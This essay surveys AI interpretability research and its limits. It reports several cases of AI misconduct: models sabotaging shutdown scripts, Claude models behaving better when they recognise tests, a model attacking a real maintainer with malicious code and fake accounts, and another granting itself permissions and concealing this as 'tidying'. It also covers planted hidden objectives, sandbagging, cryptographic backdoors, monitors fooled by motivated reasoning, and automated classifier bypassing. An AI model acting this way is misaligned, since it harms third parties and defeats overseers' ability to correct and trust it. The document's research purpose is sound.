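Sometimes the simplest method is to read what the model wrote. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, devised a test in which a model solves maths problems on a computer. The model receives notice that the computer will shut down before it can finish, and it can disable the shutdown script. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to complete the task. This looked like an instinct for self-preservation, a long-standing fear about AI.

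DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why Gemini had disabled a shutdown script while working on maths problems. White-box methods take a lot of resources to apply to a model of that size, so the team first read the reasoning Gemini had written before it acted. According to Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Gemini treated finishing the problems as its main goal and disabled the script in a misguided attempt to reach it. The team tested this explanation by changing the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths, and the resistance vanished. The team ended its investigation there, without examining any of the model's activations.

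The researchers had a hypothesis, an intervention and a clear result, while many studies of model internals lack at least one of these. But the result fits two explanations. Gemini may have misunderstood its instructions, or it may have recognised that it couldn't finish the task if it was switched off, and treated that as a reason to resist until a firm order outweighed it. A clear order would end the resistance in both cases. In the second case, though, Gemini would still have a reason to resist, and might act on it when the order is weaker or the task matters more.

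The finding also doesn't cover every model. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer instructions reduced the behaviour in OpenAI's reasoning models but didn't always end it. The strictest prompt said that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Explaining why those models still resist requires more evidence than Gemini's case provides, and it could come from further prompts, the training data or the models' activations. Reading the reasoning is still the sensible first step, as long as models write down the reasoning that matters.

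### Finding what nobody thought to look for

In all the detection and steering tests above, the researchers named the concept first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this explains why SAEs did badly. Researchers who can name a concept can collect examples of it and train a probe, which has access to everything in the activations, including whatever the SAE would lose. When they can't name the concept, they have nothing to train a probe on, but they can still look for it among the features an SAE learns without labels.

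For example, a researcher may want to know what makes people click on a news headline. An SAE trained on representations of headlines produces features for concepts such as protests, economic inequality and "how to" questions. The researcher checks which features go with more clicks, has a language model describe them and then tests those descriptions as hypotheses. Studies of how a model adds numbers or plans a line of verse are similar, because the researchers also hope to learn what the concepts are. These are the tasks for which Peng and colleagues report positive results.

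SAEs also helped in the studies that found them to be poor detectors. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that an SAE feature for question marks was one of the best at separating harmless requests from harmful ones. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team fixed the data before training any of the probes it reported, so the linear probe that beat the SAE got its near-perfect score on data the SAE had helped correct.

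Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to find a similar flaw in a dataset for telling AI-written text from human writing, in which the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. They then showed that an ordinary classifier would also have revealed the flaw. When they ran one over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation. This weakens the claim that discovery requires an SAE, but the researchers already knew what the classifier ought to find. A fairer test would give the dataset to two teams who don't know about the flaw, one with an SAE and one without.

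Another possible advantage is that SAE features carry over from one setting to another. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports results on matching statements in Lean 4, a formal language mathematicians use for computer-checked proofs, with their counterparts in three other such languages. SAE features beat the model's ordinary activations by 0.03, 0.14 and 0.30. With seven programming languages, SAE features did about as well as the activations or worse, and a baseline that compared strings of text beat them every time. SAE features may help when the same idea is written differently, but add little when the texts already look alike.

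Lamsiyah and colleagues' practical advice, drawn from the whole literature, fits these results. They recommend that someone with a known target start with a well-tuned probe, and that someone who wants to control a model's output try a simple direction in its activations before using an SAE. They consider an SAE more attractive for someone who will ask many questions about the same model or doesn't yet know what to ask. We would add that prompting should come first whenever an instruction might be enough.

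The resources each method needs support the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per training example, so a probe's 144 examples cost less than one cent. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 chip to train an SAE with 73,728 features for a single layer of a small model. That much computing time is hard to justify for one known concept, but quite reasonable for searching through tens of thousands of unknown ones.

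### Does beating a baseline measure understanding?

Some supporters of interpretability object to the strictest use of baselines. They argue that it puts researchers in the pragmatic programme at a disadvantage, because they do the extra work of studying a model's internals and then compete on practical tasks with black-box methods that don't require it. In their view, projects then survive if they improve a metric, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. Over time, the field would do worse than plain engineering at practical tasks and would also give up on the science. They conclude that researchers should commit to either engineering or science.

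They give the example of a recent technique in which one language model describes another's activations in ordinary words. Its developers acknowledge that the descriptions could include things the activations don't contain, and nobody can trace a phrase to a particular part of the activation. The technique might raise the score on a monitoring task without explaining the activations. It might also fail as a monitor by reporting suspicious thoughts that the model never had.

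The critics are right that research can help people understand a model without beating simpler methods at a task. AxBench measured whether a method can insert a topic into an answer, and a researcher who understood a model's circuits well could still lose to a one-line prompt. The study of how Claude adds two numbers would score nothing on such a test. Kantamneni and colleagues call their own test a proxy, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they say a future form of SAE may be useful even if the current ones aren't.

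Researchers can also test understanding, by asking for predictions of a model's behavior on new inputs or by hiding a flaw in a model for others to find, so the choice between understanding and results is less stark than critics suggest. These tests need baselines just as much. If an investigator using SAEs finds the hidden flaw, researchers should check whether a colleague who only talked to the model would have found it as quickly.

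## What training and behavioural tests cannot show

The main positive argument for interpretability is that an investigator who only talks to a model might miss some flaws, however long the conversation lasts. Training reinforces or corrects what a model does, so it directly shapes only the behaviour that developers observe, and different internal causes can produce the same behaviour. A model may also recognise a test and behave well for reasons that may not apply in real use. Supporters conclude that some of the evidence about a model's safety has to come from examining its internals.

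### Two models that pass every test

Two hypothetical models handle a company's files. The first never destroys evidence, while the second destroys it whenever this would help with a task, unless the situation looks like a test. A developer writes 1,000 scenarios in which the model would benefit from deleting an incriminating file. If the second model recognises every scenario as a test, both models get a perfect score. Further training on the scenarios won't fix the second model, because it does nothing in them that needs correcting. The score also gives the developer no evidence about which model is which, because both were certain to get it.

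The wary model is easier to catch if it sometimes fails to recognise a test. Suppose that this happens in a fraction q of the scenarios, and that the model deletes the file in a fraction m of those. Its chance of passing n independent tests is

(1 − qm)ⁿ.

If q is 1% and m is 50%, the model has about a 0.7% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so the developer will almost certainly catch it. If q is zero, the model passes any number of tests. Adding tests therefore helps only if the model cannot tell some of them from real use.

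The premises support the conclusion that evidence from inside the model becomes more valuable as developers lose confidence that models will mistake their tests for real situations. They don't show that the evidence *has* to come from inside, since a developer could also make the tests more realistic or monitor the model in real use. But monitoring may catch the first failure only after it has done damage, and realistic tests get harder to write as models get better at recognising tests.

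### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic lost some confidence in its behavioural tests in 2025 while testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's safety report for the model, describes 100 honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The model took no misaligned action in any of them, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the scenario seemed to be a test. The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios from its training. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model separately, could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to its awareness of being tested.

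The model's remarks had already alerted the researchers to the problem, and they examined the model's internals to find out how much difference it made. They first trained an SAE on activations from one stage of post-training and used it to compare an early version of the model with the finished one. On the honeypots, a feature for fake or suspicious content had grown most. They measured it on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about tests could not have caused the growth.

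A second comparison used only the models' outputs. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the scores that a new model and an old one gave each possible next token:

exaggerated score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

When α is 0, the result is the new model. With α set to 1 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model, the exaggerated model identified scenarios as tests more often and, in many cases, sooner. In one example, the real Sonnet 4.5 analysed a tempting scenario without mentioning a test, while the exaggerated version wrote that the scenario seemed designed to put it under pressure.

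The main experiment used steering. The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". They subtracted one direction at a time from the activations at every token and ran the honeypots again. Subtracting any of the directions made the model mention tests less often. Subtracting some of them led to misaligned actions, in at most 8% to 9% of the scenarios and usually in 5% or fewer. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features at the same strength, which led to no misaligned actions.

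In one scenario, the model works for a company and has been secretly passing the company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is coming, but the model could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The unmodified model refused to delete them, without mentioning a test. After the researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from its activations, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests the model can recognise a test, and behave differently because of it, without saying so.

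The 8% figure comes from the most effective of 14 directions, so chance may have inflated it, and 8 cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%. Anthropic also chose the strength of the steering by trial and error. The model that deleted the files did so without reasoning about whether it should, so the steering may have impaired its reasoning as well as reducing its suspicion that it was being tested. A direction might also combine recognition of tests with a tendency to behave ethically, in which case subtracting it would remove both. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because neither the prompts nor the features refer to ethics, but can't rule it out.

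A later replication makes these doubts more serious. A team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, applied the method to GLM-5, an open model. They also tried directions from contrasting prompts on unrelated subjects, such as where a book is placed. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that these changed the rate of blackmail as much as the directions for evaluation awareness did. Anthropic had used random SAE features as controls, which may be too lenient a comparison for directions that come from prompts. The replication doesn't refute the result for Sonnet 4.5, since the two models may respond differently. But an increase in misbehaviour after steering is weak evidence until researchers have also tried unrelated directions of the same kind.

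In one check without steering, Anthropic's researchers collected 1,000 responses to the honeypots from the early version of the model. Even among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of the suspicious-content feature and three related ones predicted slightly better than chance which ones were misaligned. This supports the same conclusion as the steering, but the effect was weak.

There is also good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 had really improved. Even with the most effective steering, it misbehaved less on the honeypots than the unsteered Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time. In tests of research sabotage, steering raised Sonnet 4.5's rate from zero to a few percent, while Sonnet 4's was over 40%. In tests involving financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed at zero. The blogger thezvi adds in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also improved in tests it could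 not have distinguished from real use. It therefore seems to lie between the steady model and the wary one. The result does not require scheming either, since, as the researchers point out, recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and now also looks for evaluation awareness in the records of its automated audits. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each record, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how much awareness of being tested shaped the model's behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the records scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that these scores don't measure whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The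 steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 tried to measure that, though it had faults. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Searching for planted flaws

Nobody knows how often Sonnet 4.5 would have misbehaved outside a test, so nobody can say how close the steering experiment came to the true rate. Auditing games avoid this problem because the researchers plant the flaw themselves.

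In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would be rated highly by reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They used invented documents to teach it about 52 supposed biases of these programs, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate. The model then exploited even biases that its training had not reinforced. They also trained it to conceal its goal. Four teams who knew nothing about the goal then investigated the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

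The successful teams' techniques included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The game therefore showed that SAEs can help auditors find a goal they were not told about. But like most outside auditors, the fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

The experiment was also small, with only four teams and one model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start afresh as often as necessary, and built 56 flawed models for it to audit. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising everything that Anthropic's researchers do. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that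 demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. Because the models tended to reveal their behaviours when asked, the team then trained them not to, using a milder and a stronger method.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in each set of runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It audited every model 16 times with each tool.

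| Extra tool | Type | Share of audits that found the behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings for the model's own answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

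In each of the three best tools, a second language model wrote the varied prompts. Without this help, the same techniques did no better than chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. The second tool got the model to write messages that its users might send. A model with the planted bias towards Anthropic's researchers wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which pointed the investigator to the bias.

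White-box tools helped with only some of the models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. For one planted behaviour in this group, scepticism about AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, which highlighted features for AI governance, but in 15 with either of two black-box tools. In another case, SAE features pointed quite directly to a model's cheating on programming tests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it.

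This is evidence against the view that white-box tools already make the best auditors. More troubling, white-box tools did slightly worse than chat alone on the models with stronger training against confessing. If internals are harder to fake than words, these tools should gain an advantage as models get better at keeping secrets. The black-box tools also lost most of their advantage on the hardest group, where no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

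However, *AuditBench* hardly tests the premise about models that recognise tests. Its models had learned not to confess, but they still showed their planted behaviours in the right kind of conversation, where a black-box tool could find them. A model that recognised the test would not show them. A game about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly at a task, comes closer to this case. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models in that game. They also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, because brief extra training changes only a small and readable part of a model.

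### When written reasoning misleads

Many safety researchers also rely on the reasoning a model writes before it acts as evidence. This reasoning helped OpenAI measure scheming and helped Google DeepMind explain why Gemini had disabled a shutdown script. But, as Lindsey noted in December 2026, newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning. The reasoning they do write can also make a harmful action look acceptable.

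This happened in July 2026, when AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without its usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

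In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 treated the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this explained the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm.

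After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. It still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the team added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

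The models' reasoning was a poor guide to what they would do. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any reasoning about harm to real people. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the team found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. The team calls this motivated reasoning and warns that it can defeat a monitor. In an earlier incident that Anthropic analysed, the company's own monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the reasoning made it look justified.

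These findings all come from behaviour and written reasoning, so the incident is also a success for black-box investigation. Internal evidence could help to answer two remaining questions. The first is whether Mythos 5 represented the maintainer as simulated while it attacked, or had the right information and disregarded it. Asking the model can't settle this, because it may process a direct question differently from a long task. A probe of the model's activations during the attack might settle it, if researchers had first shown that the probe works in comparable situations.

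It is also unclear why newer models did better. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in these replays, but it showed more awareness that it might be undergoing an alignment test, which Järviniemi and colleagues think may explain part of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether to attribute the improvement to this awareness or to better training. The researchers had to exclude OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the replays because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. In such cases q, the share of tests that a model fails to recognise, approaches zero.

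In a case from spring 2026, internal evidence added to what the model's behaviour showed. Claude Mythos Preview inserted code into a file to give itself a permission it should not have had, then removed the traces and described this as innocent tidying. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that researchers found representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" active at the time. They also used a tool that puts activations into words, and its output described the removal as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

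Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains tools of this kind, which consist of two language models. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. As training makes the rebuilt activations more accurate, the descriptions become more informative. Such descriptions can be wrong, so the phrase about avoiding detection is not proof, but two kinds of internal evidence agreed and contradicted the model's own account. Anyone who read the code could have seen that the model had broken a rule. The internals also provided evidence that it was hiding this deliberately, which matters a great deal to a developer deciding how to fix the problem.

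### Can anyone detect deception reliably?

Some critics accept that behaviour can mislead but doubt that interpretability is the remedy. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, the safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël argues that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". He thinks this is especially true of scheming, which he calls deceptive alignment, even though detecting it is the field's main justification.

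*AuditBench* supports Charbel-Raphaël on the search for planted behaviours, and DeepMind's study of Gemini and the shutdown script also supports him. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 is harder for him to explain, although black-box researchers have a possible substitute for steering. They could edit the model's written reasoning to include the conclusion that the situation is real. AISI's replays edited the summary of Mythos 5's work in a similar way, and this changed what the model wrote about the maintainer much more than what it did. The best way to settle the matter would be to try both methods on the same model.

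Nanda (2025), an interpretability researcher, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that neither behavioural tests nor interpretability can make us confident that an advanced AI system is honest. He once accepted the usual argument that interpretability could, because a system could say whatever people want to hear but faking its internal processes would be much harder. But current tools are imprecise, and it is very hard to prove that something is absent from a network, so a researcher who finds no mechanism for deception may have missed one. Nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough.

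One commenter on the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this problem by running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20% to 50% of even the small parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. Nanda added that a copy built from SAE features could carry over unwanted information without anyone noticing. He also worried that such a complete explanation would be a very long list of rules of thumb, which might be harmless individually but have unexpected effects together.

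Nanda concludes that neither kind of method is likely to be highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people. He tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He still wants interpretability as one of several layers of defence, because it may catch what the others miss.

An example shows how much a layer can add. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim. An internal check detects 60% of hidden aims and gives a false alarm for 5% of honest models. If it finds nothing, the odds of a hidden aim change by a factor of

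(1 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.42,

and the chance falls from 10% to about 4.5%. If the check raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 57%. Either result is well worth having, but a clean result is far from a guarantee. To get the chance below 0.1%, the developer would need six such checks, all clean and all likely to fail for different reasons. In practice, nobody has six independent ways to look for a hidden aim, and nobody knows the 60% and the 5% for a real model either. Auditing games can supply estimates, but only for planted flaws.

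A comment on Nanda's post gives a reason to expect that studying internals will be more useful for commercial models than for experimental ones. Companies put much more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly and honest than researchers put into disguising a planted flaw. A commercial model's words may therefore be less informative than an experimental model's, while its internals have faced less of this pressure. The argument is plausible, but *AuditBench* is evidence against it, because training models not to confess also made white-box tools less useful.

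### Could the weights hide bad behaviour completely?

A more radical objection comes from cryptography. Someone could write a program that behaves well unless its input contains a secret password, and store only a scrambled version from which a reader of the program can't work out the password. It is also mathematically possible to build a network in which no practical inspection could detect that a secret trigger exists. If a deceptive model were like this, interpretability would be useless against it.

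In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the mathematics but denies that it describes the models we are likely to get. The theorems are about what some network *could* contain, including mechanisms that training could not find. Training makes small adjustments, each of which has to improve the model's performance a little. It can't build a mechanism that checks for a scrambled password this way, because checking half the password correctly is no more useful than checking none of it. Vaintrob compares this with ordinary software, where engineers have proved important properties of programs that people use, because useful programs have a structure that arbitrary ones lack.

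Vaintrob also thinks that catching deception might not require explaining every neuron. An engineer can judge whether a bridge is stable without tracking the vibrations of each crystal in the steel, because only a few large-scale quantities, such as strain, link the small scale to the large. If networks are organised similarly, deception would belong to the larger scale, where only a few processes may be active on any one token, and checking each one could take little effort. Vaintrob calls this a "plausible myth" and doesn't claim it is even 50% likely. It is enough to answer the claim that interpretability can't work in any realistic case, which is Vaintrob's only aim, but it gives developers no reason to trust a particular test that finds no deception.

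The cryptographic objection applies even more strongly to behavioural tests. If a trigger is a random string of 128 bits, a tester would have to try about 10³⁸ inputs to be reasonably sure of finding it. Vaintrob's reply works best for aims that arise by accident in training. It works less well for a deliberately planted trigger, because whoever plants it can write the mechanism directly into the weights instead of relying on training to produce it. A company that downloads a model from a developer it doesn't trust therefore can't rely on either interpretability or behavioural tests, and has to limit what the model can do.

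## Whether interpretability is too slow

Interpretability may eventually detect hidden aims reliably, but too late for the first models in which they are dangerous. The argument for shrinking the field for this reason depends on four premises: very capable AI is near, reliable interpretability is further off, nothing will close that gap, and partial progress in the meantime is worth little. If all four are true, researchers should work on something that would help sooner, such as better training data or behavioural tests.

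### Amodei's forecasts

Dario Amodei, one of interpretability's most prominent supporters, thinks very powerful AI could arrive before the field is ready for it. In April 2025 he wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a true "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, meaning a check-up that would very probably find a wide range of problems in even a very advanced model, such as a tendency to lie or to seek power. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, which would be three to nine years earlier.

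Amodei concludes that the field needs much more effort, because he rejects the other two premises. He thinks partial progress is useful, since every advance lets people diagnose more of a model's problems. He also thinks people can narrow the gap both by speeding up interpretability and by gaining more time for it. Google DeepMind and OpenAI could put more resources into the research, and neuroscientists and other academics could contribute, since much of the work needs little computing power. Governments could restrict chip exports to China, which he thinks might give democracies a lead of a year or two, and they could use part of that lead to get interpretability ready. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. The lead would also provide more time only if the leading companies chose to wait, and they compete with one another too.

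A month later Hendrycks and Hiscott drew the opposite conclusion in AI Frontiers. They wrote that more than a decade of work on mechanistic interpretability had brought almost no returns, so funders should scale it down and plan on the assumption that it will fail. Their argument relies on the field's record, but that record reflects fewer people and less money than a decade of work suggests. In a 2025 interview with Nanda on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, the host estimated that probably a handful of people had worked in the field five years earlier. Nanda estimated a couple of hundred by then. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention spending of "millions of dollars", but a single training run of the larger Olmo 3 model cost $2.75 million.

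They make a better point about Amodei's MRI analogy. A real MRI scan can show which areas of the brain are involved in a task, but it can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron. They take this as support for studying large patterns of activity in a model instead of its circuits. A similarly coarse scan of a model might also be ready well before anyone could reverse-engineer the whole model.

### What became of the 2027 goal

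Amodei's essay also announced Anthropic's goal of having interpretability reliably detect most model problems by 2027. This is hard to reconcile with a wait of 5 to 10 years for an MRI, unless detecting "most" problems requires much less than an MRI or the goal assumed a much greater effort. The deadline is also ambiguous. As of early December 2026, it is less than a month away if "by 2027" means the start of the year, and about thirteen months away if it means the end.

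Anthropic publishes its main safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and the October 19, 2026 version does not include this goal. According to the roadmap, interpretability has become an important part of how the company assesses alignment, and all its recent system cards include interpretability evidence. In the same update, the company retired a broader alignment goal in its current form while it considers which goals would be most effective. As part of that goal, the company had tested its arguments for its models' safety on deliberately flawed models, but less extensively than it had intended.

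Anthropic now uses interpretability routinely, but the evidence so far indicates that it has not yet met the goal of reliably detecting most problems. Lindsey, whose team now favours work that can help within 18 months, wrote on December 3 that white-box monitoring urgently needs improvement and evaluation. In *AuditBench*, white-box tools helped with only some of the models. If Anthropic did announce success, outsiders would find the claim hard to check, because nobody has a complete list of a commercial model's problems and so nobody can calculate what share was detected.

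### How fast the research has moved

Critics who call interpretability slow often cite a study of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) investigated how the model answers multiple-choice questions. They studied only how it gets from the right answer to the matching letter, not how it knows the answer. Small models lack this skill. A version with 7 billion weights chose the right letter 26% of the time, barely better than guessing among four options, while the full model did so 68% of the time.

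Each of Chinchilla's 80 layers has a block of neurons and 64 attention heads, which move information between tokens, for a total of 5,200 components. The team measured how much each component directly raised the score of the right letter, and found that 45 of them accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. They then ran the model on one question while replacing those 45 components' activations with the ones from another question. The model mostly answered with the letter that was right for the other question.

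Some of the 45 were heads that look back at the label of the right answer and copy it. The team guessed that these heads find "the Nth item in a list", whatever the label. To test this, they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P. A simplified version of the heads had worked as well as the original on ordinary questions, but with the new labels it recovered only a third to a half of the performance that depended on the heads. The heads evidently also depend on the particular letters A to D.

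Hendrycks and Hiscott correctly describe the study by Lieberum and colleagues as an intensive, months-long effort that produced a partial explanation of one narrow task. But Lieberum and colleagues reported that the standard techniques basically kept working at this scale, and that the infrastructure was a "massive" pain. A team has to build most of that software only once, so the months spent on the first circuit in a large model are a poor guide to how long the next will take.

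By March 2025 Lindsey and colleagues could trace many different behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a person needed only a few hours to understand the circuits behind a short prompt. That is still far too slow for a whole model, which Amodei expects to contain millions of circuits. If there were just one million, and each took three hours, the work would take three million hours, or 25 years for a team of 60 people, and nobody would still be using the model by then.

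In 2026, researchers therefore began handing much of the work to AI agents. Agents wrote the neuron descriptions in Goodfire's technical paper, and Cammarata, who considers most neurons readable, proposes running experiments "at agentic scale". Describing a model's parts this way is much faster than the work on Chinchilla, which took months.

Researchers are moving more slowly towards a complete account. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines an obstacle to reading a network the way people read a program. When a network squeezes many features into a small space, its weights can imply a strong connection between two features that are never active together. Anyone reading the weights would mistake this connection for part of a mechanism, although it does nothing useful. Turner and colleagues looked for such connections in a one-layer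 model because nobody had yet been able to point to particular examples in a trained language model. A tiny model is a sensible place to start, as fruit flies were in genetics, but this work dates from August 2026, four years after Chinchilla, which had 80 layers.

### How fast the models have moved

AI systems took on longer and harder research in 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and did better than human researchers on an open problem: how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it.

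In October Anthropic reported on an automated system that looks for ways around the classifiers that stop the company's models from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system with outside experts who had competed for bounties between April 20 and September 11. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 contests and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

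A third change, in November, makes interpretability harder. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Interpretability tools therefore have to reveal more than they would have in 2025.

In its October roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including AI as soon as early 2027. The company is judging its own products, and it benefits from appearing to be ahead. Still, Amodei's predicted date for very capable AI looks about right so far, and his predicted date for the scanner is years away.

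### What a speed-up would change

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how much the remaining time depends on automation. It takes at face value Amodei's range, which is one person's bet. Five to 10 years from April 2025 is April 2030 to April 2035, which leaves 3.4 to 8.4 years from December 2026. If AI agents made the research s times as fast from now on, the remaining time would be divided by s.

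| Speed-up | Years remaining | Scanner ready |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.4 to 8.4 | April 2030 to April 2035 |
| 2 times | 1.7 to 4.2 | August 2028 to February 2031 |
| 3 times | 1.1 to 2.8 | January 2028 to September 2029 |
| 5 times | 0.7 to 1.7 | August 2027 to August 2028 |

If very capable AI arrives at the end of 2027, a threefold speed-up in research would make the scanner ready at almost the same time on the optimistic end of the range, and nearly two years late on the pessimistic end. Having it ready in time on the pessimistic end would require about an eightfold speed-up. If the AI arrives at the end of March 2027, even the optimistic end requires more than a tenfold speed-up, which is too much to count on.

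The table may also count some of the speed-up twice, because Amodei's forecast assumed the field would continue on its trajectory at the time. Anthropic was already using AI to label features and trying to automate the search for circuits.

Automation could speed up capability research as well. Let R be the time remaining until the scanner and D the time remaining until very capable AI, both without further automation. If interpretability then goes s times as fast and capability research c times as fast, the scanner comes first only if

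R/s < D/c, which is the same as s/c > R/D.

With R at 3.4 years and D at 1.1, interpretability research has to speed up about three times as much as capability research for the scanner to be ready in time. If both go ten times as fast, the scanner is still late. The delay is shorter, but the AI may also do much more in each month of it.

### Is checking the bottleneck?

Supporters of interpretability who rely on automation can point to agents that already describe neurons, audit models for planted flaws and examine the records of Anthropic's own alignment tests. But the two research successes Anthropic reported were on problems with a clear way to score results, which much of interpretability lacks. An attempt to get past a classifier either works or doesn't, and a newly trained model gets a score on a test, so agents can try many ideas and keep the best ones.

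Explanations of a network are harder to score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested an automated score that was often about as high for random networks as for trained ones. Agents told to raise that score could produce a million accurate descriptions that reveal very little about what a model had learned.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that interpretability researchers can trick themselves very easily. He cited a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They seemed to have changed a stored fact, because the model also gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. Later researchers found that if a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". The edit had probably added a new fact so strong that it overrode everything else, rather than replacing the old one. Nanda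 has made a similar mistake, in a paper whose hypothesis seemed well supported until others found that parts of it were wrong. He adds that experienced researchers often disagree about how to interpret a given experiment.

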